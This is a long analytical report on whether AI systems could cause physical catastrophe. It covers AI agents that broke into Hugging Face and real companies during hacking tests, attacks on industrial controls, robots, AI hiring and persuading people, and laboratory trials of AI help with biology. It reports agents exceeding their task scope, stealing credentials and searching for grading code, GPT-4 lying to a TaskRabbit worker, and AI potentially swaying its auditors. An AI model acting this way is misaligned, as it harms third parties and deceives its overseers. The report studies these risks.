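| What the agent was trying to do | Access gained | Harm done | What kept the harm small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn how a hacking test was scored (Hugging Face) | 41 servers, full control of at least one machine, company credentials | Private data copied; machines rebuilt and credentials replaced | Narrow aim; most agents stopped for unknown reasons; staff locked out the rest |
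| Take a flag from a fictional company (Opus 4.7) | A real company's credentials and several hundred database rows | Credentials taken and data exposed | Narrow aim; the victim noticed nothing |
| Take a flag by publishing a booby-trapped package (Mythos 5) | 15 systems ran the package; further access at a security company | Credentials taken | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
| Solve a hacking challenge by way of an open-source project (AISI) | None, because the attempts failed | None known | The maintainer refused the code |
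| Book a full gym class | Another customer's booking | One lost place on a waiting list | Narrow aim |

### What kept the damage small

Hugging Face lost little even though the agents had far more access than they used. They had full control of a server and the keys to cloud accounts, so they could probably have deleted data or stolen customers' private models, but neither would have helped them learn about the scorer. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said his biggest takeaway was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, July 2026). One of the main coordinating agents seems to have lost interest in the attack when others found no link between Hugging Face's servers and the test.

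The agents' aims therefore probably limited the damage more than anything else did. The attack on the Asia-Pacific government fits this explanation, since whoever launched it presumably wanted the records.

But an agent's narrow aim offers only limited protection, because the agent can also do harm that doesn't serve that aim. The agents sent so much traffic to OpenAI's package service that it went down. When Claude published the package that ended up on the security company's scanner, it did not know the company existed. The agents were also willing to break things when that looked useful. Several tried to crash their target programs in the test, hoping that easier ones would replace them.

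Moral restraint did little to limit the attack. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to join, another that held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials, and a third that dropped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset after another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). These were exceptions, and many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task and then took part anyway. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did.

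80,000 Hours argues that the damage might have been far greater if the agents had picked a more critical organisation with weaker security, and says nobody knows what a similar swarm would do to a bank or a hospital. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI was lucky the breach hit another AI company rather than ordinary people.

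Luck only partly explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face and not a hospital. They went there because they expected to find material about the test, which a hospital would not have had. Chance played a much larger part in Anthropic's cases. Opus 4.7's victim happened to have the same name as a company that a test designer had made up, and another victim was the one that turned up in a scan of 9,000 targets. If either had been a hospital, nothing in the set-up would have steered the model away from it.

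Defenders had mixed results. PyPI's automatic checks and the open-source maintainer were both effective. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, according to CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment*, but the activity had begun three days earlier and the institute had no system designed to monitor its tests in real time. Hugging Face's AI-based alerts caught the intrusion, but when its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters that could not distinguish investigators from attackers blocked the requests. The company had to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, on its own machines.

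At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the ones coordinating the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but nobody has identified it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, after activity had already fallen a long way. We don't know what the full group would have reached if it had kept running for another day and a half.

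These incidents don't test whether anything lasting prevents AI agents from causing physical harm. The published accounts describe agents reaching servers, databases and websites, and none mentions an agent gaining control of machinery. That limited reach is enough to explain why nobody was hurt, but it doesn't explain why so little data was lost.

### Negligence or loss of control

News reports said the agents had "gone rogue", a phrase many experts dislike. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, blames the companies. He argues that a language model produces plausible text, which doesn't necessarily respect human norms. If a company connects the model to hacking tools and lets a program carry out whatever it proposes for days without supervision, he says, it will eventually do something unacceptable. Newport compares this to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog and calls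 it "spectacularly negligent".

There is plenty of evidence of negligence. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after investigating a compromise of the package service. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, told Scientific American that the system appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored. Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values. AISI acknowledges that its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*.

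Others worry that the word "rogue" excuses the companies. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted by Ahmed (2026) in *‘Going rogue’*, says that Anthropic's agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. That is a fair description of a model that believes it is in a simulation, but not of Opus 4.7 once it had recognised that its target was real. It also doesn't fit the Hugging Face attack, where the agents had been told to use only the specified weakness. Hobbhahn accepts "rogue" only in the sense that the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, and doesn't suggest that the model had malicious goals of its own.

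Newport's explanation also doesn't account for how many of the models wrote that they were breaking the rules, which we would not expect if they simply lacked a sense of what is acceptable. OpenAI's review of a training run that contributed to the research model points to a different cause. During that run, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and grading code, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. This suggests the model had learned to persist when the permitted route failed. Better supervision of the test would have caught that tendency but not removed it.

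80,000 Hours treats the Hugging Face case as a loss of control, and it was one if that means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they do not notice or cannot promptly stop. This definition applies regardless of who was at fault. A driver who falls asleep is negligent and also loses control of the car, and the same is true of OpenAI, which took 12 days to find out what its agents were doing. Most of the argument over the word "rogue" is about blame or about whether software can have motives.

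Calling the agents "rogue" doesn't change how severe the harm was, since Hugging Face had to replace the same credentials either way. "Rogue" behaviour is also a poor measure of danger. Newport names Tesla's self-driving technology as an example of AI that nobody fears will go rogue, yet driver-assistance systems have been involved in dozens of deaths, while no deaths have been traced to the agents' intrusions.

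How people react to an incident can matter more than what it is called. Schneier argues that the same intrusion would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He also asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under US computer crime law, and compares the case to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that escaped onto the early internet.

The two views differ most in what they imply about future incidents. If careless testing is the whole explanation, developers can fix the problem fairly easily by disconnecting test machines from the internet, telling the model which systems are in bounds, and monitoring what it does. Intrusions should then become rare. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their released products would have detected or blocked the behaviour. If the tendency comes from training, it will be present wherever the agents are used, including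 in jobs where companies deliberately give them access. Cotra, one of the investigators, takes the more worried view and calls the case a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence.

The evidence so far favours a mixture of causes. Anthropic's models used access that somebody had left open, and closing it should help. OpenAI's agents broke through a weak barrier. Better test environments would not have prevented the gym booking, which involved no test, or most of the 24 incidents METR took from public documents, which it believes happened during real use.

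## From software to machines: control systems, vehicles and robots

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over servers, which can do very little physical damage to their surroundings. To cause physical harm, a software failure has to reach operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance from Australia's cyber security agency and its foreign partners, lists dams, wastewater treatment and traffic control as examples of what OT runs. Programmable logic controllers do much of this work. AFCEA, an association for people in military communications and cyber security, describes them as specialised computers that read data from sensors and use it to control equipment such as electrical breakers and gas valves.

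### The obstacles between a network and a machine

An attacker, whether a person or an AI system, normally has to get past five obstacles to do lasting damage.

An attack on an industrial control system starts with getting into the network. Many companies keep the office network separate from the industrial one, so an attacker who can read every email at a waterworks may still be unable to open its valves. The attacker then needs access to the controllers or to the screens operators use to run them.

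Access to a control system isn't much use without knowledge of the process. A stranger looking at a list of 400 valves doesn't know which ones matter or how much pressure the pipes can take, and is more likely to stop the plant than to wreck it. Even someone who knows the process has to defeat the independent safety devices to cause serious damage. These include relief valves, trips that cut the power to a machine running too fast, and separate safety controllers that shut the process down when a reading passes a limit, regardless of the main controller's commands. Some of these devices are purely mechanical, so software can't change their settings.

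Finally, the damage has to be slow to repair. Engineers can reset a tripped breaker in minutes, but a large transformer often takes two years or more to replace. Software can cause such lasting damage. In a 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory, engineers wrecked a 27-tonne diesel generator using only remote commands.

An attacker who got past all five obstacles at one site would still be far from causing a catastrophe in the sense used here. The deadliest industrial accident on record, the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, happened at a plant where several safety systems were out of service. Estimates of the deaths range from about 3,800 to over 20,000, and even the higher number is only 2% of a million. To do worse, an attacker would have to succeed at many plants or damage something a whole region depends on, such as the electricity grid. In a 2015 scenario by Lloyd's of London and the University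 of Cambridge, malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and 93 million people lose power. The US economy loses between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion, well over the $100 billion threshold even at the low end.

### How far attackers got without AI

Stuxnet is the only well-known case in which malware destroyed industrial machines in large numbers. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. From about 2009 until its discovery in 2010, it made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably broke about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to two years.

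The attackers behind Stuxnet needed extraordinary knowledge of the Natanz plant and reportedly practised on copies of its centrifuges. They used that knowledge to make Stuxnet act only on equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. Stuxnet spread to around 100,000 computers but seems to have broken nothing elsewhere because of this check, which a less careful designer could have left out.

The attacks on Ukraine's power grid did not go as far. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over operators' screens at three electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers, whom the US government has identified as Russian military intelligence officers, had been inside the companies' networks for months. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, but the companies had to work with crippled control systems for much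 longer.

A year later, malware opened the breakers at a single transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. The attackers also tried to disable devices that protect the lines and transformers, but failed. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, later concluded that they probably meant for equipment to be damaged when engineers switched the power back on.

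In 2017 attackers gained access to the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Their malware, Triton, could have let them turn off the protection against a fire or a release of toxic gas. Their mistakes set off two emergency shutdowns, in June and August, and the investigation of the second exposed the intrusion. The plant lost production, but nobody died and there was no explosion. The US government later imposed sanctions on a Russian state research institute over the attack.

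None of these attacks became a catastrophe, but the reasons differ. At Natanz the attackers wanted to break one kind of machine in one place. In Saudi Arabia the safety system worked as designed, and the attackers also made errors that a more careful team might avoid. In Ukraine the engineers could undo the damage quickly because they could still run the grid by hand.

Manual operation is a weaker protection elsewhere. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) describes an industry coalition's report, which cites a survey of industrial organisations. Only 15% of respondents said their organisation could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. Many of the others could presumably keep part of their plant running, but if the controllers stayed down for a week, most could not count on doing what the Ukrainian engineers did.

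### What AI has done to industrial systems

Attackers have already used AI against real industrial systems, with limited success. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, including the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey metropolitan area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reconstructs the attack on the utility from more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that the AI had written.

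The intruder, who had shown no interest in industrial equipment, asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. Claude found a server that connected the network to the control systems and identified the server as a valuable target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None of the passwords worked, and Dragos saw no sign that the intruder got into the control systems another way.

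Claude got into the office network and supplied some of the industrial knowledge that the intruder lacked, but a password stopped it from reaching the equipment. Dragos concludes that the models added no new industrial attack capability, and says it has not seen real attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure autonomously. The company worries more that AI makes it easier for intruders already inside an office network to notice control systems. Dragos sells industrial security, so it had little commercial reason to understate the threat. But the models in this case date from last winter, and today's are considerably more capable.

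In August five US agencies published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), which warned of a wider campaign. Attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers that were exposed to the internet or otherwise poorly protected. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings. The scripts read data from the controllers and in some cases wrote data to them. The targeted models include safety controllers.

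The agencies describe this as reconnaissance and preparation, and report no damage. They also believe AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time such work takes. It isn't clear why the attackers have gone no further. They may not yet know enough about the plants to cause much harm. Or they may be states that want the option of causing harm later, in which case the lack of damage so far reflects their plans more than any obstacle.

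Laboratory tests have gone further than these attacks. AISI built Cooling Tower, a seven-step simulation of an attack on an industrial control system. At first no model could finish it. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the control system. By 13 May, Mythos had completed the simulation in about three of ten attempts, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Safety News*.

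In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of realistic practice networks for testing AI attackers, still showed clear weaknesses in leading systems. They completed a fair share of the tasks, but they often failed at long sequences of steps, fell for decoys and left traces that a defender could notice. Jones (2026) reports in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that, in tests, Claude helped exploit flaws in controllers of a kind that water utilities use.

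The strongest result came in October from the consulting firm Booz Allen, which tested AI models on eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective. They worked through unfamiliar systems, adapted when something blocked them, and moved physical equipment. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

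These tests differ too much to plot on one graph, but the change since the spring is hard to dismiss. In Cooling Tower, the models first failed at steps that required ordinary hacking, a skill at which AI has improved very quickly. Models would probably do worse at a well-run plant, since AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and nothing happened when a model set off an alarm. The results may be more representative of attacks on the neglected controllers that the US agencies describe. Destroying equipment is also harder than moving it, because the attacker usually has to defeat its safety devices as well.

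### The German substations

On 1 September 2026, somebody attacked the German grid physically, without going through its computers. That morning, explosive devices caused short circuits at a substation near the Jänschwalde coal plant in Brandenburg, and one generating unit shut down temporarily. That evening, a short circuit at the Bergheim substation near Cologne took five more coal units offline. ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) puts the combined capacity of those five units at 4,200 megawatts.

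Amprion, the grid operator, said the attack had not affected the supply to consumers, according to The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026), and the plants' owner expected all five units back by the weekend. The lost capacity was about a twentieth of Germany's peak demand. Grid operators across continental Europe together keep fast reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, so the attack exceeded the loss they plan for if all five units dropped out at once.

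The grid's protection worked as intended. A short circuit makes protective equipment disconnect lines and generators before they burn out, which is probably why the units were out of action for only days. Martin Braun, who directs the energy research institute Fraunhofer IEE, explains in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026) that operators run the high-voltage grid so that it stays within safe limits after any one significant component fails. Electricity can take other routes, and other power plants can raise their output.

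Braun doesn't think this makes the grid safe against every attack. He says that whether it collapses depends on which parts fail, whether they fail together, and how the grid is running at the time, so there is no fixed number of lost megawatts or substations beyond which it would automatically collapse. He considers long regional outages plausible and a long nationwide one much harder to cause.

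Two other failures support that view. In January, arsonists burned cables near a power plant in south-west Berlin, and 45,400 households and 2,200 businesses lost electricity, some of them for four days. That attack removed far less capacity than the one at Bergheim but affected far more people, presumably because the district had no other route for its power. In April 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power without any attack, after rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another. Operators restored almost all of the supply by the next morning, which is reassuring because it shows that even a complete collapse need not last if the equipment survives.

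The German attacks needed very little technology. ABC News' *Police arrest suspect in Germany power grid attacks after dayslong search* (2026) describes homemade devices and letters that justified the attacks as a fight against fossil fuels. On 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man with explosives near another power plant, and the German interior minister said the authorities believed a single activist was responsible. Federal prosecutors took over the case two days after the arrest because of its scale, according to Abendzeitung's *Über 160 Sabotageziele?* (2026), whose headline raises the possibility of more than 160 targets. Nothing in the news reports suggests that AI played any part.

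Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) argues for some humility about rogue AI, since a low-tech saboteur did more real damage than thousands of agents. The comparison is a little unfair, because the saboteur meant to cause damage and the agents were working to finish a task. But it suggests that the skill needed for an attack was never the grid's main protection. If one person with homemade devices can disconnect five power station units in an evening, attacks are probably rare because few people want to carry them out and are willing to risk prison.

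The threat of prison can't deter an AI agent, but the agent also can't walk up to a power line. It would have to get in through the network and face the obstacles that the saboteur avoided. If it got past them, it could act at many sites in the same second, whereas he had to travel from Brandenburg to the Rhineland between attacks. Braun considers simultaneous failures the most dangerous.

### Machines that a model steers directly

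When a company puts an AI model in charge of a robot or a vehicle, it gives the model access to the equipment and much of the knowledge needed to run it. The remaining barriers to physical harm are the safety devices, the people nearby and the physical limits of the machine.

The model's own training is not a reliable substitute. In 2024 Alexander Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested three systems in which a language model controlled a robot or simulated vehicle, including a commercially available robot dog. They got all three to comply with harmful requests, such as driving into people, that a chatbot would normally refuse. Models have changed a lot since then, so the success rate is out of date, but someone who puts a chatbot in a robot still can't assume that it will keep refusing harmful requests.

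How much harm such machines could do depends heavily on how many there are and what could stop them.

| Machines | Number | What can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | About 4.7 million in use at the end of 2024 | Fences, light barriers and emergency stops; most are bolted to the floor and run fixed programs |
| Humanoid robots | About 13,000 shipped in 2025 | Emergency stops, short battery life, limited strength |
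| Waymo robotaxis | About 3,000 at the end of 2025 | Remote staff and other road users; passengers can ask the car to pull over |
| US Teslas with driver assistance | About 2 million in a 2023 recall | A driver with a brake pedal |

The robotaxi and humanoid fleets have probably grown since then, but the danger from today's robots is still limited. To kill a million people, 3,000 robotaxis would each have to kill more than 300, which is implausible. With ten times as many cars, each would still have to kill more than 30. Industrial robots are far more numerous, but a welding arm can reach only people inside its fence.

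The same arithmetic doesn't rule out a disaster with ordinary cars that receive software updates over the internet. A disaster involving two million of them would need only one death for every two cars. Drivers protect against this, as do brakes with a physical connection that still works when the software fails. Some manufacturers are now replacing that connection with electronics, and robotaxi companies have removed the driver, so both protections could become rarer for reasons unrelated to how intelligent the software is.

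Drones are different because an armed drone is designed to do damage and has no safety device to prevent it. Ukraine alone made about two million drones in 2024. Human pilots steer most of them, though some can guide themselves over the last few hundred metres. People still have to build each one, arm it and carry it within range of a target.

### One fault in many machines

Many machines can also fail together without being attacked. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who monitored 2,232 US hospitals from outside, detected disruption at 759 of them.

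CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not receive the correction, so people had to repair them in person. Nearly all of them were working again after about ten days. The insurance analysts Parametrix estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion, about a twentieth of what would count as a catastrophe. Most of the harm was delay while the computers were down and people did some of their work manually.

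Robotaxis have failed in a similar way on a small scale. In June 2022, nearly 60 Cruise robotaxis lost contact with the company's server over about 90 minutes, and some of them blocked a street in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in the same city turned off many of the traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm, and so many requests came in at once that the answers were late. Cars stood still in traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

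Stopping is usually the safest thing a car can do, although a stopped car can hold up an ambulance. A ventilator or a cooling pump is dangerous when it stops. We can therefore learn something from the CrowdStrike fault and the robotaxi stoppages about machines that can fail by stopping, but very little about machines that have to keep running. None of these incidents involved a fault that made thousands of machines actively do the wrong thing.

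Waymo's cars have had a fault of that kind. In December 2025 the company recalled its software because the cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, about 20 times in Austin alone according to the school district. Every car had the flaw, but it only showed when a car met a school bus, so the incidents came one at a time and the company could correct the software before a child was hurt. A shared flaw is much more dangerous if something triggers it in every machine at once, such as a date, an update or an attacker's message. More machines would be exposed to this if manufacturers of cars, robots and industrial equipment all came to rely on the same few AI models.

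### Which obstacles more capable AI weakens

More capable AI clearly weakens the early obstacles. Models have already broken into office networks, found control systems that their users weren't looking for, and reached industrial equipment in the laboratory. The need to understand the industrial process is also becoming less of an obstacle. The makers of Stuxnet needed a team of specialists and probably a replica of the plant, whereas Claude learned about the Monterrey server from the manufacturer's documentation. But much of what an attacker would need to know about a particular plant, such as which pump is unreliable, may be known only to the people who work there.

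Independent safety devices can be software-based or mechanical, and the two need to be considered separately. A safety controller that runs on software and is connected to a network can be hacked, as the Triton attackers showed. More capable AI would probably make fewer of the mistakes that led to their discovery. A spring-loaded relief valve is no easier to defeat than it was in 1984, provided it is maintained.

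AI capability has the least effect on repair. It doesn't make a transformer harder to replace or stop an engineer from closing a breaker by hand, and it may help operators find faults faster. The indirect effect could still be serious, because a more capable attacker could choose the equipment that takes longest to replace and damage it at many sites before anyone repairs the first. Spare transformers and staff who can run a plant without its computers would limit the harm from such an attack, but they cost money every year, even when there is no attack.

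## From software to people: paid helpers, users and laboratory novices

An AI system that can't break into a plant's network might still get a person to enter the plant. It could hire someone for a task or trick them into it, persuade someone to act out of conviction, or give a willing person a skill they lacked. The last has the clearest path to a million deaths, because the skill could be making a pathogen, and a contagious disease keeps spreading without further effort from whoever released it. COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people by the official count alone.

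### Hiring and tricking people

In a safety test before GPT-4's release in 2023, researchers at the organisation now called METR gave the model a task that involved a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether the model was a robot, it claimed to have a vision impairment. A researcher had to operate TaskRabbit for the model.

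Today's agents can hire people without that help. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets software post jobs, choose workers and pay them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent with access to such services gains the physical abilities of anyone it can hire, including driving cars and moving objects. The platform reports more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026).

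Actual work seems much scarcer. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February. The offers had places for 12,049 workers and had received more than 50,000 applications, but only 295 places were filled. According to Futurism, a *Wired* reporter offered his services for $20 an hour, well below the default $50, and at first heard nothing.

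About a third of the offers came through channels built for software, though a person could have written them and used a script to post them. The site labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 offers, including all those that came through the software channels, so workers had no reliable way to tell whether an AI system had come up with an offer.

Mehta and Deshkumar judged roughly one offer in six to be some kind of abuse, such as opening fake accounts, posing as another person or scouting for information. None of their six categories involves violence. The median pay across all the offers was $25 per worker. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 offers with one false alarm, but the site had no such screening. The researchers wrote the rules after classifying the same offers by hand, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

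An AI agent called Luna has more experience as an employer. According to *World's first AI store manager*, it received $100,000, signed a lease in San Francisco, haggled with suppliers and hired staff. In August it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. According to Pandey in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, people at Andon Labs, the company running the experiment, reviewed the decision and carried it out. An AI system can evidently direct employees, though in Luna's case people could step in.

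To do physical harm through a hired person, an AI system would need someone who either doesn't understand what the task is for or doesn't care. Human organisers have recruited both kinds of people. In 2017 two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport, and he died. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank show. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser had taken the job from Russia's Wagner Group through messages on Telegram, which an AI agent could also have sent.

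The warehouse fire did about £1 million of damage, so it would take tens of thousands of such fires to reach the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe. Hired people would matter much more where one small act has a large effect, such as connecting a device to an industrial network that an attacker couldn't reach from outside. A worker is more likely to ask questions about a job like that. The police can also question anyone they catch, and they did catch the London arsonists. But an agent that lost one worker could hire another the same day, as long as it still had money and an account.

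### Persuading people

Most research on AI persuasion measures opinions. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments in which more than 76,000 people discussed over 700 political issues with 19 models. The research shows that chatbots can change people's views, but does not show whether people then act on those new views or whether a skilled person would have been just as convincing.

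In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat. AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1) and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did (6.7 to 9.7).

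The advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and pace, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching vanished (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). This suggests that the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did better by offering more facts in the time available, not through any special insight into what moves people. That is somewhat reassuring, but chatbots outside a laboratory are not held to human length and pace.

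An AI's effect on people's opinions is a poor guide to its effect on their actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions, for seven minutes on average. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in total, a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a neutral one did. But across models and strategies, the correlation between changing opinions and gaining signatures was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither distinguishable from zero. Facts changed the minds of people who disagreed with a petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with it.

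Signing a petition takes almost no effort, and the participants were paid to stay in the conversation. Donating money is a slightly harder test. In the last of the experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But persuading someone to donate is still very different from persuading them to commit a crime.

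No ethical experiment could measure how well a chatbot incites violence. If violence works at all like petitions, the main danger lies with people who are already inclined towards it. The man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after a chatbot encouraged him fits that pattern, and the suicides of people who were already in distress may fit it too. Distance may also weaken an instruction. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 people gave what they believed was the maximum electric shock on the orders of an experimenter in the room. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, about one in five did. Historians have since questioned how many participants believed the shocks were real.

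To cause a catastrophe through persuasion, an AI would need to persuade either a very large number of attackers or a few with unusual power. If a chatbot with a hundred million users talked one in a million of them into an attack, and each attacker killed ten people, 1,000 people would die, which is appalling but a thousandth of the threshold. A military officer or a chemical plant operator could do far more harm, but they usually have colleagues, procedures and training that the participants in these studies lacked. In AISI's tests, an agent used invented identities to pressure an open-source maintainer, who refused.

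An AI system might also persuade the people who supervise it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a system with the wrong goals could influence the judgement of those auditing it. This could matter even if nobody became violent, because an approver would only need to accept a plausible explanation for a risky request. An AI system can write 300 words of such explanation in a second.

### Teaching people: the laboratory trials

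For AI teaching to cause a mass-casualty outbreak, someone must want one, obtain the materials, complete every laboratory step and produce something that spreads. Public health measures must then fail to stop it. Controlled trials cover only the laboratory work.

The largest one so far took place between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. The tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Assessors did not know which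 group each participant was in.

Four of the 77 participants with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI seriously hindering participants, but also with it more than doubling their chance of success.

Other measures were more favourable to AI. Among participants with AI, 68.8% grew healthy cells, against 55.3% of those without it, though this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from 0.74 to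 2.62.

The trial was too small for the success rates it observed. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the observed rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The headline result of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference, although the trial counts against a very large effect.

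Written tests gave a very different impression. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3, one of the models the participants used, had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on written and computer-based problems from about 5% to over 17%.

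| What novices had to do | Without AI | With AI | Estimated effect of AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written and computer-based biology problems | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct | Odds 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| Grow healthy cells in a laboratory | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded | Success rate 1.25 times as high |
| Finish all three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24 to 2.62) |

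The gap may exist partly because experts write the test questions, using expert vocabulary and selecting the relevant facts in advance. A novice has to work out what to ask and then judge the answer. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that many benchmarks use images chosen for scientific papers, whereas real laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous images.

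### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Many people read the Active Site result as proof that the need for *tacit knowledge* protects us. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to put into words, such as telling from the look of a dish of cells that something is wrong. The need for it is a real obstacle in science. The sociologist Harry Collins found in the early 1970s that no laboratory he studied could build a new type of laser from published papers alone. The groups that succeeded had all been in touch with someone who had built one.

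A later study of the Active Site data, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, complicates that reading. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the hardest-looking task, assembling DNA. One part of the task, working out which pieces of DNA to use, could be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people as choosing correctly, and only 12 of them succeeded at the task, which made the lab work look like the problem. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. On that count, the success rate at the bench was as high as 41%.

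The models often gave wrong advice and handled vague questions badly. Participants used Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, o3 and similar systems, with GPT-5 available for the last two weeks. These models are now about a year and a half old, and Rodriguez and colleagues, who work on biological security, report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. Correct advice would have helped some of the people who failed, but we can't tell how many, because those who chose the wrong DNA might also have failed at the hands-on work.

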